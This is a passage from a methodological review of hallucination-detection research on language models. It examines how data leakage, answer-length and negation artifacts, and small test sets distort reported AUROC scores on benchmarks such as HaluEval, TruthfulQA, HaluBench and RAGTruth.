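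Tong and colleagues note that part of the increase could come from a second difference in protocol, since the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation and the random-split scores from separate held-out sets. Combining scores from five separately trained classifiers can lower an AUROC somewhat, because their scales may not match. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because the perturbation method went through much the same change and gained only 0.009, and the neural network had less training data in the random split (70 percent of the questions) than five-fold cross-validation would allow. A clean comparison would use five folds both times and change only the grouping.

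The neural network plausibly gained more because it is more flexible. With 4,096 inputs, it can easily learn to recognise a few hundred people, whereas the perturbation method has far fewer inputs, a strong penalty and many features that measure changes in preference. Hidden states do not necessarily cause the problem, since a version of the perturbation detector that used only compressed hidden states, for both candidate names and without any perturbation, still reached 0.894 with people grouped.

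None of this proves that the network recalled people. A direct test would score each question, without the hidden states, by the share of wrong answers among the training questions about the same person. If this method scored close to 0.9 on a random split, recall alone could explain the network's result.

### Why some overlap does little harm

Having related items in both training and test data inflates a score only if the group they belong to predicts the label and the detector can identify the group. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) uses linear probes to detect wrong answers to numerical questions about companies' financial filings. One of its two datasets has 1,138 questions on 278 documents, about four per document, and allowing questions about the same document in both training and test data raised AUROC by up to 0.03. A linear probe has limited capacity to memorise documents. Labels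 may also cluster only weakly by document, because a model can find one figure in a report and then miscalculate the next. Wang's control with an untrained model split the data by question, so shared documents may have slightly raised its score too.

Recognising which group an item belongs to does little to help predict its label when every group contains both labels. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, made a clean version and one to three corrupted versions of each of 500 arithmetic problems, inserting a wrong intermediate result into each corrupted version. Their probe detects whether the text contains an inserted error. Keeping all versions of a problem in one fold changed AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five model set-ups. AUROC was also above 0.99 either way, which left little room for an increase.

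Overlap can even lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe that detects conflicts between a passage and what the model has memorised. Each example with a conflict is paired with a near-copy without one. When a random split separates a pair, the closest training example to the test example has the opposite label. At layer 8, the probe's accuracy was 0.244 on the random split, far below chance, and 0.56 when pairs stayed together. With so little signal at that layer, the probe seems to have labelled test examples by their resemblance to training examples. The best layer reached about 0.88, so a researcher who compared layers on the random split could have picked the wrong layer.

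Exact duplicates are the most extreme kind of overlap. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers and used probes to tell their activations apart. As a control, Zolfaghari trained another pair on random data unrelated to honesty and fitted a probe to distinguish them. Its AUROC was suspiciously close to 1. Some activation vectors, averaged over short or formulaic responses, were bit-for-bit identical, and copies appeared in both training and test folds. A probe can label such a test vector correctly by matching it to its duplicate in the training fold.

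Zolfaghari then kept each cluster of duplicates in one fold, but the control probe still scored about 0.99 to 1.00. The duplicates were a leak, but the near-perfect score did not depend on them, because fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace in the activations whatever the data. An AUROC this close to the maximum cannot show how much the leak contributed. In the main comparison of honest and dishonest models, where each question could also appear with both labels, grouping by question lowered AUROC by at most 0.019.

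### Choosing what to keep together

The right grouping depends on what the researcher claims the detector can do. The last column shows how far AUROC fell in these studies under the stricter test.

| Claim: the detector works on | Keep on one side | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | Exact duplicates | – |
| New questions | All answers to a question, and its rewordings | 0.02–0.13 for HARP and LOTUS |
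| New people or documents | All questions about the person or document | 0.01–0.22 in the ScientistQA table; up to 0.03 for financial documents |
| New domains or datasets | The whole domain or dataset | 0.07–0.16 between two financial datasets |

A random split of answers is a fair test of the first claim. For example, a company that monitors replies to a fixed list of customer questions can let its detector learn which questions the model tends to get wrong. But the detector's score on that split is weak evidence of how well it would work on a chatbot that anyone can ask anything.

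Keeping all responses to a prompt in the same split can still leave related items in both training and test data. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked models for the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and labelled a response wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. They grouped responses by prompt, but the same invented number can occur in responses to different prompts. A classifier that saw only the numbers reached an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen. Some of that performance may come from learning which ranges look implausible, since the classifier read fragments of each number. Some may come from memorising numbers already known to be fake, which would help in use only when the same invented numbers recur. Li, Ma and Wang acknowledge that their data cannot show how well detection would work on unseen numbers.

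Groups can also overlap, because a ScientistQA question involves two people and either may appear in other questions. A strict split puts questions that share a person in the same group, then merges groups that share a question. If this links most of the dataset into one large group, the researcher can instead reserve a set of people for testing and drop every question that mixes them with the rest. The inner folds of nested cross-validation need the same grouping, or the choice of layers and penalties will favour detectors that have memorised people in the training data.

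Tong and colleagues trained detectors on ScientistQA and tested them, unchanged, on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The perturbation method scored 0.931 and the Aiersilan-style detector 0.677, which supports the ranking from the person-grouped test. The perturbation method scored higher than it had on ScientistQA, possibly because the new questions covered well-known people and buildings and the model had learned about both candidates in each. The new scores are therefore better evidence of which detector transfers than of how much performance drops when the domain changes.

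### Confidence intervals that respect the groups

Related answers also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a detector classifies 80 percent of 1,000 answers correctly, with ten answers for each of 100 questions. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013 and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 77.5 to 82.5 percent. But a detector that misjudges one answer to a question will often misjudge the others. If its successes on two answers to the same question have correlation ρ, the variance of its measured accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question.

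At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the interval widens to 74–86 percent. A simpler detector with a known accuracy of 76 percent would look clearly worse under the first calculation, but not under the second.

AUROC has no equally simple correction, so researchers usually bootstrap it. They randomly draw as many groups as the original data has, with replacement, include every answer from each group drawn, and recompute the AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the values form the interval. Drawing single answers instead would treat ten answers to one question as ten independent pieces of evidence. Wang resamples documents 2,000 times and scores both detectors on the same draw each time, which gives an interval for the difference between their scores.

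The bootstrap should resample groups at least as large as those kept together when splitting the data. If a study splits by document but resamples individual questions, its confidence intervals will still be too narrow. The bootstrap also tends to understate uncertainty when there are only ten or twenty groups, however many answers each contains, but 278 documents are plenty.

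## Answers whose wording reveals the label: HaluEval and TruthfulQA

A grouped split does not help when right and wrong answers differ in style throughout a dataset. Benchmarks that supply a right and a wrong answer to each question are prone to this. A researcher puts one of the two answers after the question, runs a language model over the text and tests whether a detector can classify the answer as right or wrong. The model under study wrote neither answer, so any difference in style comes from how the benchmark's makers produced them.

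In HaluEval QA, the question-answering part of the 2023 benchmark HaluEval, an answer's length usually reveals whether it is right. The dataset contains 10,000 questions, each with a background passage, a right answer and a wrong answer written by a language model. The right answers average 2.3 words and the wrong ones 11.2. For a question about who directed a film, the right answer might be just a name and the wrong one a full sentence naming someone else. A detector can tell these apart by counting words, without any information about films. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.970 for word count alone on 10,000 HaluEval answers.

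*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had already described the length gap. Newer datasets have it too. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings and found that wrong answers averaged 76.5 words and right ones 35.0.

Researchers can check for such clues with a surface baseline, a simple classifier given only an answer's visible form. If a probe on hidden states scores no higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence that the hidden states contain information about truth.

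Other controls can miss the effect of answer length. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained DeBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on HaluEval and then removed the background passages from the test items. F1, a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, fell from 0.96 to 0.73 for summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for question answering. The paper attributes the small drop for question answering to implausible names and numbers in the wrong answers, which the classifier can spot without the passage. Answer length explains the small drop at least as well, and the control cannot separate the two explanations because the classifier still saw the whole answer.

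### Six features of an answer's form

In September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* applied a surface baseline to TruthfulQA and 13 other benchmarks. The baseline is a logistic classifier that uses six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negation words, its share of hedges such as "probably", its word count, its average word length, and its share of distinct words. None of these can encode whether a statement is true. For datasets of paired answers, five-fold cross-validation keeps both answers to a question in the same fold.

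| Dataset | Contents | Texts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Short factual answers | 20,000 | 0.944 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Conclusions of medical studies and invented alternatives | 20,000 | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers to questions about misconceptions | 1,580 | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| FEVER | Claims to check against Wikipedia | 13,332 | 0.548 | 0.578 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 3,676 | 0.502 | 0.509 |

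The features that reveal the label differ between datasets. On HaluEval QA, the clue is almost entirely length, and the AUROC drops to 0.544 without the features for length and word variety. On MedHallu, word count alone reaches 0.710, so other features contribute a good deal. On TruthfulQA, removing the two negation features lowers the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592. The word "no" occurs in 195 of the 790 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 right answers and no wrong ones.

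The negations in TruthfulQA's correct answers may be natural, since the benchmark asks about myths and superstitions. The right answer to a question about what happens when someone breaks a mirror, for example, is that nothing does. *Judging by the Cover* concedes that a negative answer is often apt, but argues that wording shouldn't reveal so much in a general test of truthfulness. Even if the negations are natural, a probe that has learned from these answers to associate "no" with truth will apply that association to topics where right answers contain no more negations than wrong ones.

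### Pruning TruthfulQA

*Judging by the Cover* also offers a way to remove the clues. For each pair of answers it computes

b = Σ |β| · |Δ|

where β is the classifier's weight for a feature and Δ is the difference between the right and the wrong answer on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole, so pairs with a high b are the ones that most reinforce the pattern. The algorithm then works as follows:

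1. Remove the pair with the highest b, and refit the classifier on the rest.
2. Repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is no higher than 0.53.
3. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUROC at or below 0.53.

This leaves 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528 (95 percent confidence interval 0.503 to 0.557). The algorithm chose the pairs using the same score that it then reports, and this selection bias lowers the score rather than raising it, as selection bias usually does. The true leakage from these six features is therefore probably a little higher than 0.528.

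Other clues may remain. *Judging by the Cover* cites an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to choose between TruthfulQA's answers without seeing the question. The model got 83 percent right, but that figure overstates the problem because a language model can recognise some false statements from its own knowledge. For example, the claim that watermelons grow in someone's stomach is plainly false even without the question.

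Pruning also changes what the benchmark covers. It keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. If negation is the natural way to answer a question about a superstition, pruning removes sound questions along with the wording that reveals the label.

The paper's most useful experiment tests whether classifiers on internal representations learn the clues. For each of nine frozen language and embedding models, the paper trains a logistic classifier on the model's representations of the TruthfulQA answers, then has the classifier pick the true statement from each of 131 new pairs. The false statements are long and contain negations and a hedge, while the true ones are short and positive. Guessing would get 50 percent right. The classifier on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7 percent after training on all of TruthfulQA,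 24.2 percent after training on random subsets of 476 pairs, and 45.0 percent after training on the pruned set. Five of the nine classifiers trained on the full dataset did worse than guessing, so they had learned to treat style as a sign of truth.

The reversed statements are unnaturally worded because each had to assert a myth in negative words. One example in the instructions begins "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads". Pruning made the classifiers more robust to reversed wording, but it made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers on another 131 pairs of ordinary statements, which were written without any instruction to imitate or reverse the style.

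### Ready-made answers and repeated sampling

Ready-made answers also distort comparisons between probes and methods that sample several answers to a question. Aiersilan's *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (June 2026) used three small models and 400 items from each of four datasets. It reported AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for probes and at most 0.541 for sampling methods.

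The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the ready-made answer. The sampling methods measured how much five or ten new answers from the model differed from each other, without using the ready-made answer. When a question's right and wrong answers are both in the data, they therefore get the same sampling score, apart from random variation between draws. Scores for right and wrong answers then have the same distribution, so the AUROC is 0.5 however well the method works on answers the model wrote itself.

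Aiersilan attributes the low scores to the mismatch, but still concludes that probing is more effective in this setting. That is true only because the sampling methods had no way to succeed. When models write the answers themselves, either approach can perform better, as the opposite results of Farquhar and colleagues and of *OpenHalDet* show.

Comparing the probes with baselines that predict the label from an answer's form alone is more informative. These baselines come from *Judging by the Cover*, which used more items and sometimes a slightly different version of the dataset.

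| Dataset | Probes | Six surface features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.973 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.925 | 0.715 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.578 |
| Made-up statements about capitals, elements, books and planets | 0.998–1.000 | – |

The probes' near-perfect scores on HaluEval are the least impressive among the natural datasets, because six style features computed without the model come within 0.025 of them. The probes beat these features by about 0.2 on TruthfulQA and by more than 0.3 on FEVER, which this kind of style cannot explain.

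Repeated facts are another likely source of the perfect scores in the last row. Aiersilan built one true and one false statement from each of 78 facts, which makes only 156 statements, so the 400 items must repeat facts. The split balanced right and wrong answers but did not keep items about the same fact together, so a probe could recall facts from its training items.

Answer length may also explain another result on HaluEval. Aiersilan measured how widely the last token of an answer spreads its attention over the preceding text. In the first layer, this measure separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval, but it worked much less well on the other datasets. Aiersilan attributes the difference to the fact that only HaluEval supplies a passage, on which attention can concentrate when the passage supports the answer. But HaluEval also has an extreme length gap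 between right and wrong answers, and the number of tokens affects how attention spreads. Repeating the test with answers of matched length would show which explanation is right.

### PARALLAX

In May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from flaws like these. Their study, PARALLAX, tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and six datasets, and the most successful ones on 11 more models. Their control was the program that only compares wording. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.77 on HaluBench, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They treat a detector's result as suspect unless it beats the control's score by at least 0.05.

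The control's formula, as printed, gives one number for each pair of answers. Computing an AUROC requires a number for each individual answer, so the formula alone does not determine how the control ranked them. This hardly matters for HaluEval, because word count and the six features reach 0.970 and 0.973 by methods that are easy to repeat. The figures for the legal dataset and HaluBench depend more on how the control scored individual answers.

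Hussain and Kantarcioglu also ran a more direct test on HaluEval with their own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in the hidden state between layers. It scored 0.96 on the ready-made answers but only 0.62 when Llama wrote the answers. They attribute most of the original score to the artifact. But the drop of 0.34 reflects two changes. Llama's answers lack the length clue, and they contain a model's real mistakes, which may be harder to detect than mistakes invented for a benchmark. Either way, 0.62 is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to use the probe.

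They conclude that most established detectors perform near chance under controlled conditions. The two consistent exceptions they name are DRIFT and an older method, SAPLMA, which applies a simple probe to the last token's hidden state at one layer.

On TruthfulQA, the exceptions rarely beat the control's score of 0.69 by the required 0.05. SAPLMA did so with two of the 12 models and DRIFT with one. With Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA narrowly met the margin at 0.751, while DRIFT missed it at 0.729. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored only 0.656, whereas Aiersilan reported 0.914 for the same kind of probe on the same model and dataset. Both studies compressed the model to four bits. They selected answers and split the data differently, but neither paper adequately explains so large a gap.

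Hussain and Kantarcioglu's low scores for older detectors are weaker evidence against those detectors than they appear. Semantic entropy scored 0.50 to 0.54 on the four datasets with ready-made answers, but any method that samples from the question alone must score near chance there. Other low scores may reflect how Hussain and Kantarcioglu implemented the methods, although they re-ran several with corrected official code. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval in their study, while similar probes in Aiersilan's study scored at least 0.997. A working probe should easily detect the difference between two-word and eleven-word answers. On HaluBench, the text of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper puts five older detectors between 0.49 and 0.62, but the table lists three of them at 0.67 and a fourth at 0.31, which would be 0.69 with its ranking reversed.

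DRIFT's own scores also vary from one part of the paper to another, all with Llama-3.3-70B.

| Dataset | Main comparison | Check of high scores | Transfer experiment, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.640 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.890 | 0.401 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | – | 0.595 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.804 |

Different training sets might explain some of this, but they don't easily explain a MedHallu score of 0.55 in one place and 0.89 in another. The finding about HaluEval stands because other studies reproduce it, but the ranking of the 22 methods is less reliable.

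### Is HaluBench free of the problem?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu regard two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of the artifact. The strongest positive result in PARALLAX comes from HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both score about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and average 0.88 over the 12 models. Both probes are near chance on RAGTruth, so most of the evidence that probes are useful comes from HaluBench.

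*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek et al., 2024) introduced HaluBench to evaluate a language model that detects hallucinations. According to *FlashAttention with Statistics*, HaluBench's 14,900 answers consist of 10,000 from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth and 1,000 each from four other sources. *Judging by the Cover* found that the 10,000 were copied verbatim from HaluEval QA with their original labels, and that the six surface features reach an AUROC of 0.971 on them.

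Patronus AI, the company behind HaluBench, knew of the problem. *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, which Nomic wrote with Patronus, describes a map that places answers with similar meanings close together. Right and wrong answers formed separate clusters, although the map used neither the passage nor the question. This happened only in the HaluEval part of HaluBench, and the page presents HaluBench as the more rigorous benchmark for that reason. But the HaluEval part makes up two thirds of HaluBench. On the full benchmark, *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports scores of 0.720 from answer length and 0.842 from a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the answer.

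Whether the overlap undermines PARALLAX depends on which items it used. The paper's learning curves imply a training set of about 400 HaluBench items. In a random draw of that size, some 270 would come from HaluEval. A detector could then score above 0.91 without any ability to find errors in the rest. Suppose it gives HaluEval's wrong answers the highest scores, HaluEval's right answers the lowest, and every other answer the same score in between. If both parts contain the same share of wrong answers, the pairs of one wrong and one right answer divide like this:

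| Where the two answers come from | Share of pairs | Detector's success |
|---|---|---|
| Both from HaluEval | 45% | 1.0 |
| One from HaluEval, one from another source | 44% | 1.0 |
| Both from other sources | 11% | 0.5 |

The AUROC is 0.45 + 0.44 + 0.11 × 0.5, or about 0.95. Mixed pairs count as successes because wrong HaluEval answers rank above all other answers and right ones rank below them. Length alone gives a lower AUROC, since long answers from the other sources are often right, but a probe that also detects HaluEval's style could come close to 0.95.

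Several results in PARALLAX suggest that its sample included HaluEval items. The text control's 0.77 would be surprising if the sample contained only the other sources, where Nomic found no visible link between wording and label. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, the best transfer between any two datasets in the study. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's table lists HaluEval as having ready-made answers and HaluBench as having answers that models generate live, although they describe this result as transfer within one type of dataset.

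That classification is puzzling, because every HaluBench item comes with a stored answer and a label. If the 12 models wrote new answers, HaluEval's length gap would not carry over to them. The scores fit stored answers better. With DRIFT, the four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 got 0.896 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama got a similar 0.915, but models so different in size would make different mistakes if they answered the questions themselves.

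One contrary result is SAPLMA's reported 0.54 on HaluEval items, but this is hard to reconcile with its 0.91 on a random sample of HaluBench. If the 0.54 were right, even perfect success on all other pairs would give only 0.45 × 0.54 + 0.55, or about 0.79. Either the sample contained few HaluEval items or the 0.54 is wrong, and Aiersilan's results make an error more likely.

The score of 0.91 is therefore not evidence that probes can detect errors without the artifact, though it doesn't prove that they can't. DRIFT beat the text control by 0.144, but it beat the word-based classifier, which scored 0.842, by only about 0.07, and those two scores come from different samples. Testing the same probes on the 4,900 items from other sources would do much to show whether they detect errors without the artifact.

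*FlashAttention with Statistics* kept some of the HaluEval items as well, by selecting equal numbers of right and wrong answers at every length. This left 1,108 of the 10,000 HaluEval answers, and 6,008 answers in total. Predicting errors from length then scored 0.500 on the HaluEval answers and 0.586 overall, this time because shorter answers were slightly more often wrong. Matching on length controls only for length, so the wording of an answer may still hint at whether it is right.

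Another option is to replace the ready-made answers with new ones. In *CHORD* (2026), the language model reads HaluEval's passage and question and writes its own answer, without seeing the stored wrong one. Any link between length and error then comes from the model's own behaviour, and a detector may fairly use it. But each new answer needs a label. *CHORD* uses the stored right and wrong answers as references for labelling, which can reintroduce an artificial link between length and label if the labelling method favours answers that are as long as the reference.

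## Conflicting results on one dataset: RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids HaluEval's contrived wording because models wrote all its answers and people labeled them. It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. According to *CORTEX* (2026), it is the only public dataset for this setting in which people marked the unsupported words precisely enough to test detectors token by token. Many claims about detectors therefore depend on it, and they conflict, with AUROCs from below 0.5 to 0.92.

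### The dataset

Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six models and collected 17,790 answers. The three tasks were answering an everyday question from three web passages, describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record (data-to-text), and summarising a news article. Two annotators read each answer independently and marked any text that the source contradicts or doesn't support. For 91.8 percent of answers, they agreed on whether anything needed marking. A true statement still counts as unsupported if the source doesn't contain it, so the label measures faithfulness to the source. Detector studies usually treat an answer as hallucinated if any part of it is marked.

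The share of such answers varies enormously:

| Model that wrote the answers | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32% | 84% | 22% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 93% | 65% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 86% | 46% |

Ranking all 17,790 answers by the rates in this table, without reading any of them, gives an AUROC of 0.84. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the task and the model that wrote the answer.

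The test set contains 150 prompts per task and all six answers to each prompt, for a total of 2,700 answers. The other 15,090 answers are for training, and no prompt appears in both sets.

### ReDeEP and the data-to-text rule

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector on a theory of why models stray from their sources. It scores an answer by

H = Σ α·P − Σ β·E

P measures how much a feedforward layer, where models seem to store facts from training, changes the prediction of the next token. E measures how closely the text resembles the parts of the source that an attention head focuses on. The sums run over a few selected layers and heads, and α and β are weights. A high score suggests that the model relied on facts stored in training and made little use of the source.

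The better of ReDeEP's two versions scored slightly higher than every competing method on all three Llama models. It scored 0.746 against 0.729 for the best competing method on Llama-2-7B, 0.824 against 0.809 on Llama-2-13B, and 0.752 against 0.709 on Llama-3-8B. The scores pool the three tasks.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (September 2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues identified task type as a confounder. Data-to-text prompts contain a record in JSON, a structured data format, and most answers to them contain unsupported claims. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others. Of Llama-2-7B's 450 test answers, 226 contain unsupported content and 224 are sound. The rule flags 123 of the unsupported answers and 27 of the sound ones. For a yes/no rule, AUROC is the average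 of the accuracy on these two groups, here (123/226 + 197/224) / 2 = 0.712.

To control for the confounder, they scored ReDeEP separately within each task, using its token-level version:

| Model | Task-only rule | ReDeEP, all tasks | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
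| Llama-3-8B | 0.708 | 0.753 | 0.597 | 0.508 | 0.559 |

When each of Llama-2-7B's unsupported answers is paired with each of its sound ones, only 27 percent of the pairs come from the same task. The within-task scores imply that ReDeEP ranks about 55 percent of those pairs correctly, compared with 80 percent of the pairs that mix tasks. The task-only rule ranks 79 percent of the mixed pairs correctly, counting ties as half, so ReDeEP barely improves on the rule for those pairs. The problem comes from pooling the tasks, which Niu and colleagues had avoided by also reporting their detection results for each task.

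Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth also fell to near chance on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama-2-7B, five detectors had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. For three of them, including the linear probe, the way Dubanowska and colleagues computed AUROC may have contributed to the drop. The figures for these three match an AUROC computed from yes/no predictions, which ignores how the detector ranks answers. A detector whose threshold doesn't suit SQuAD can flag nearly everything and score 0.5 even if its ranking is good. This problem doesn't seem to affect ReDeEP (0.516) or SAPLMA (0.552), so the evidence that those two failed to transfer is stronger. The labels changed too, since a language model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers instead of checking them against the source.

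The same calculation probably understates how well the linear probe did within tasks on RAGTruth. The probe scored 0.64 to 0.69 for Llama-2-7B, so hidden states seem to carry some information beyond the task.

### From near chance to 0.92

In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report even weaker results. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations. But their table shows two scores outside that range, 0.78 for a detector based on how activations vary between repeated answers and 0.39 for one called PRISM. DRIFT and SAPLMA, the probes that did well on HaluBench, scored about 0.47.

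By contrast, *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reported AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the full test set. Its probes use an observer, a separate model that reads the source, the question and the finished answer but writes nothing. Each probe averages the observer's hidden states at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, compresses the average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. Qwen2.5-14B was the best of four observers. Combining its probe with LettuceDetect, a smaller model trained to mark unsupported words, raised the AUROC to 0.924.

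These scores suggest that when a model reads an answer, its hidden states reflect whether the source supports the text. They are not evidence that the writing model had any internal sign of its mistakes, because the observer didn't write the answers.

Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they chose two settings on the test data. One is the weight given to each detector in the combination, where their choice of 0.45 gained 0.0004 in AUROC over equal weights. The other is the compression to 512 numbers, which beat 256 by at most 0.007. Because they had scored about 944 configurations on the same test set, they also chose the best combination of weight and observer on random halves of the data and scored it on the other halves. The AUROC on the halves used for choosing was too high by only 0.002, so selection on the test data is a negligible part of the result.

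Answer length matters a little more, with an AUROC of 0.664 on its own. When Rathmayr and colleagues grouped answers into ten bands by length and compared only answers within the same band, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

They also report results for each model that wrote the answers, which removes that model as a confounder but leaves task type. The task-only scores from Dubanowska and colleagues provide the missing baseline:

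| Model that wrote the answers | Task-only rule | Observer probe | Probe with LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.759 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Average | 0.757 | 0.857 | 0.896 |

The probe beats the rule by 0.10 on average, so it must use something besides the task and the writing model. For Mistral, the margin would be smaller if the rule ranked all three tasks, because Mistral's summaries are much worse than its answers to questions. That rule would reach about 0.81. For GPT-4, the margin is 0.035 and is based on only 42 unsupported answers, so it could be due to chance.

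Within tasks, the best probe scored 0.880 on data-to-text, 0.858 on question answering and 0.838 on summaries. The writing model still confounds these scores. On the whole dataset, knowing only which model wrote an answer scores about 0.85, 0.73 and 0.78 on the same tasks, so the probe may add little on data-to-text. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report scores with both task and writing model held fixed, but they released their prediction for every answer, so anyone could compute them.

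They are somewhat reassured by a transfer test, in which probes trained only on RAGTruth scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question answering. This is weak evidence, because longer answers are more often unsupported in both RAGTruth and HaluEval's question answering, where answer length alone scores 0.97. The same probes scored 0.682 to 0.804 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries.

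### Why 0.47 and 0.89?

Chance in a small test set cannot explain the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers and kept a fifth for testing, about 31 with one label and 69 with the other. With a test set of that size, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.063 for a detector no better than chance. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.89, it is about 0.04, so a score of 0.47 would be about ten standard errors too low.

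The confounders explain some of the difference in results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, so it may contain no data-to-text answers. If so, task type would barely help predict which answers are unsupported, because the other two tasks have nearly the same rate of unsupported answers. But the observer probes score at least 0.858 on question answering and 0.770 on summaries, still far above 0.57.

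Differences in features explain only part of the conflict. SAPLMA uses only the last token, and Rathmayr and colleagues found that using a single token near the end, instead of averaging over the answer, lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.12. But DRIFT averages over the answer, and a variant that joined the averaged hidden states of several layers, without computing differences between them, also scored 0.47.

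The amount of training data is a more likely explanation. PARALLAX trained on 400 answers and *Grounding Probes* on 15,090. The observer probes scored only 0.733 to 0.803 in a cross-validation on 5,000 answers, with 4,000 used for training in each round. Even with all 15,090, their scores dropped to between 0.786 and 0.851 when Rathmayr and colleagues used the full hidden state with the default penalty. DRIFT had 49,164 features to fit to 400 answers. It scored 0.91 on HaluBench with just as few answers, but the stylistic clues there are probably much easier to learn.

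The labels may also not match the answers. RAGTruth labels answers from six models, which don't include Llama-3.3-70B, the model PARALLAX tested. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the model responds freely on this dataset, but they don't explain how its responses were labeled. If Llama wrote new answers and the labels described the old ones, even a perfect detector could score near chance. If Llama only read the stored answers, it was acting as an observer, and the small training set becomes the most likely main cause of the gap. Training an observer probe on 400 answers and scoring it on the standard test set would show how much of the gap comes from training set size.

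### What a small failed replication can show

With 100 test answers, a detector must score above about 0.62 before a standard test can distinguish it from chance. The probability of reaching that threshold, called statistical power, depends on how good the detector really is:

| True AUROC | Power with 100 test answers | Power with 2,700 test answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 12% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 36% | over 99% |
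| 0.65 | 67% | over 99% |
| 0.70 | 90% | over 99% |

A weak but real detector would therefore usually fail the smaller test. DRIFT's score of 0.47 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.59, so it rules out a strong detector but not a weak one. The uncertainty may be smaller, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu's published confidence intervals for HaluBench are about as narrow as 500 test answers would give. If they also scored all 500 answers on RAGTruth, the standard error is 0.028 and the upper limit is about 0.53.

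Either way, the limit applies to the probe as they trained it. A larger test set would measure that probe more precisely, but it would not show how well the same design could perform with 15,000 training answers. The 22 failures on one sample are also not 22 independent pieces of evidence, since a fault in the labels or the stored activations would affect many of the methods at once.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also attribute the ceiling of 0.57 to the dataset. A failed replication can't establish that, and the observer probes' results contradict it. Before attributing a failure to the dataset, researchers should show that their pipeline can reproduce a known positive result on the same data, such as the 0.64 to 0.69 that a linear probe achieved within tasks.

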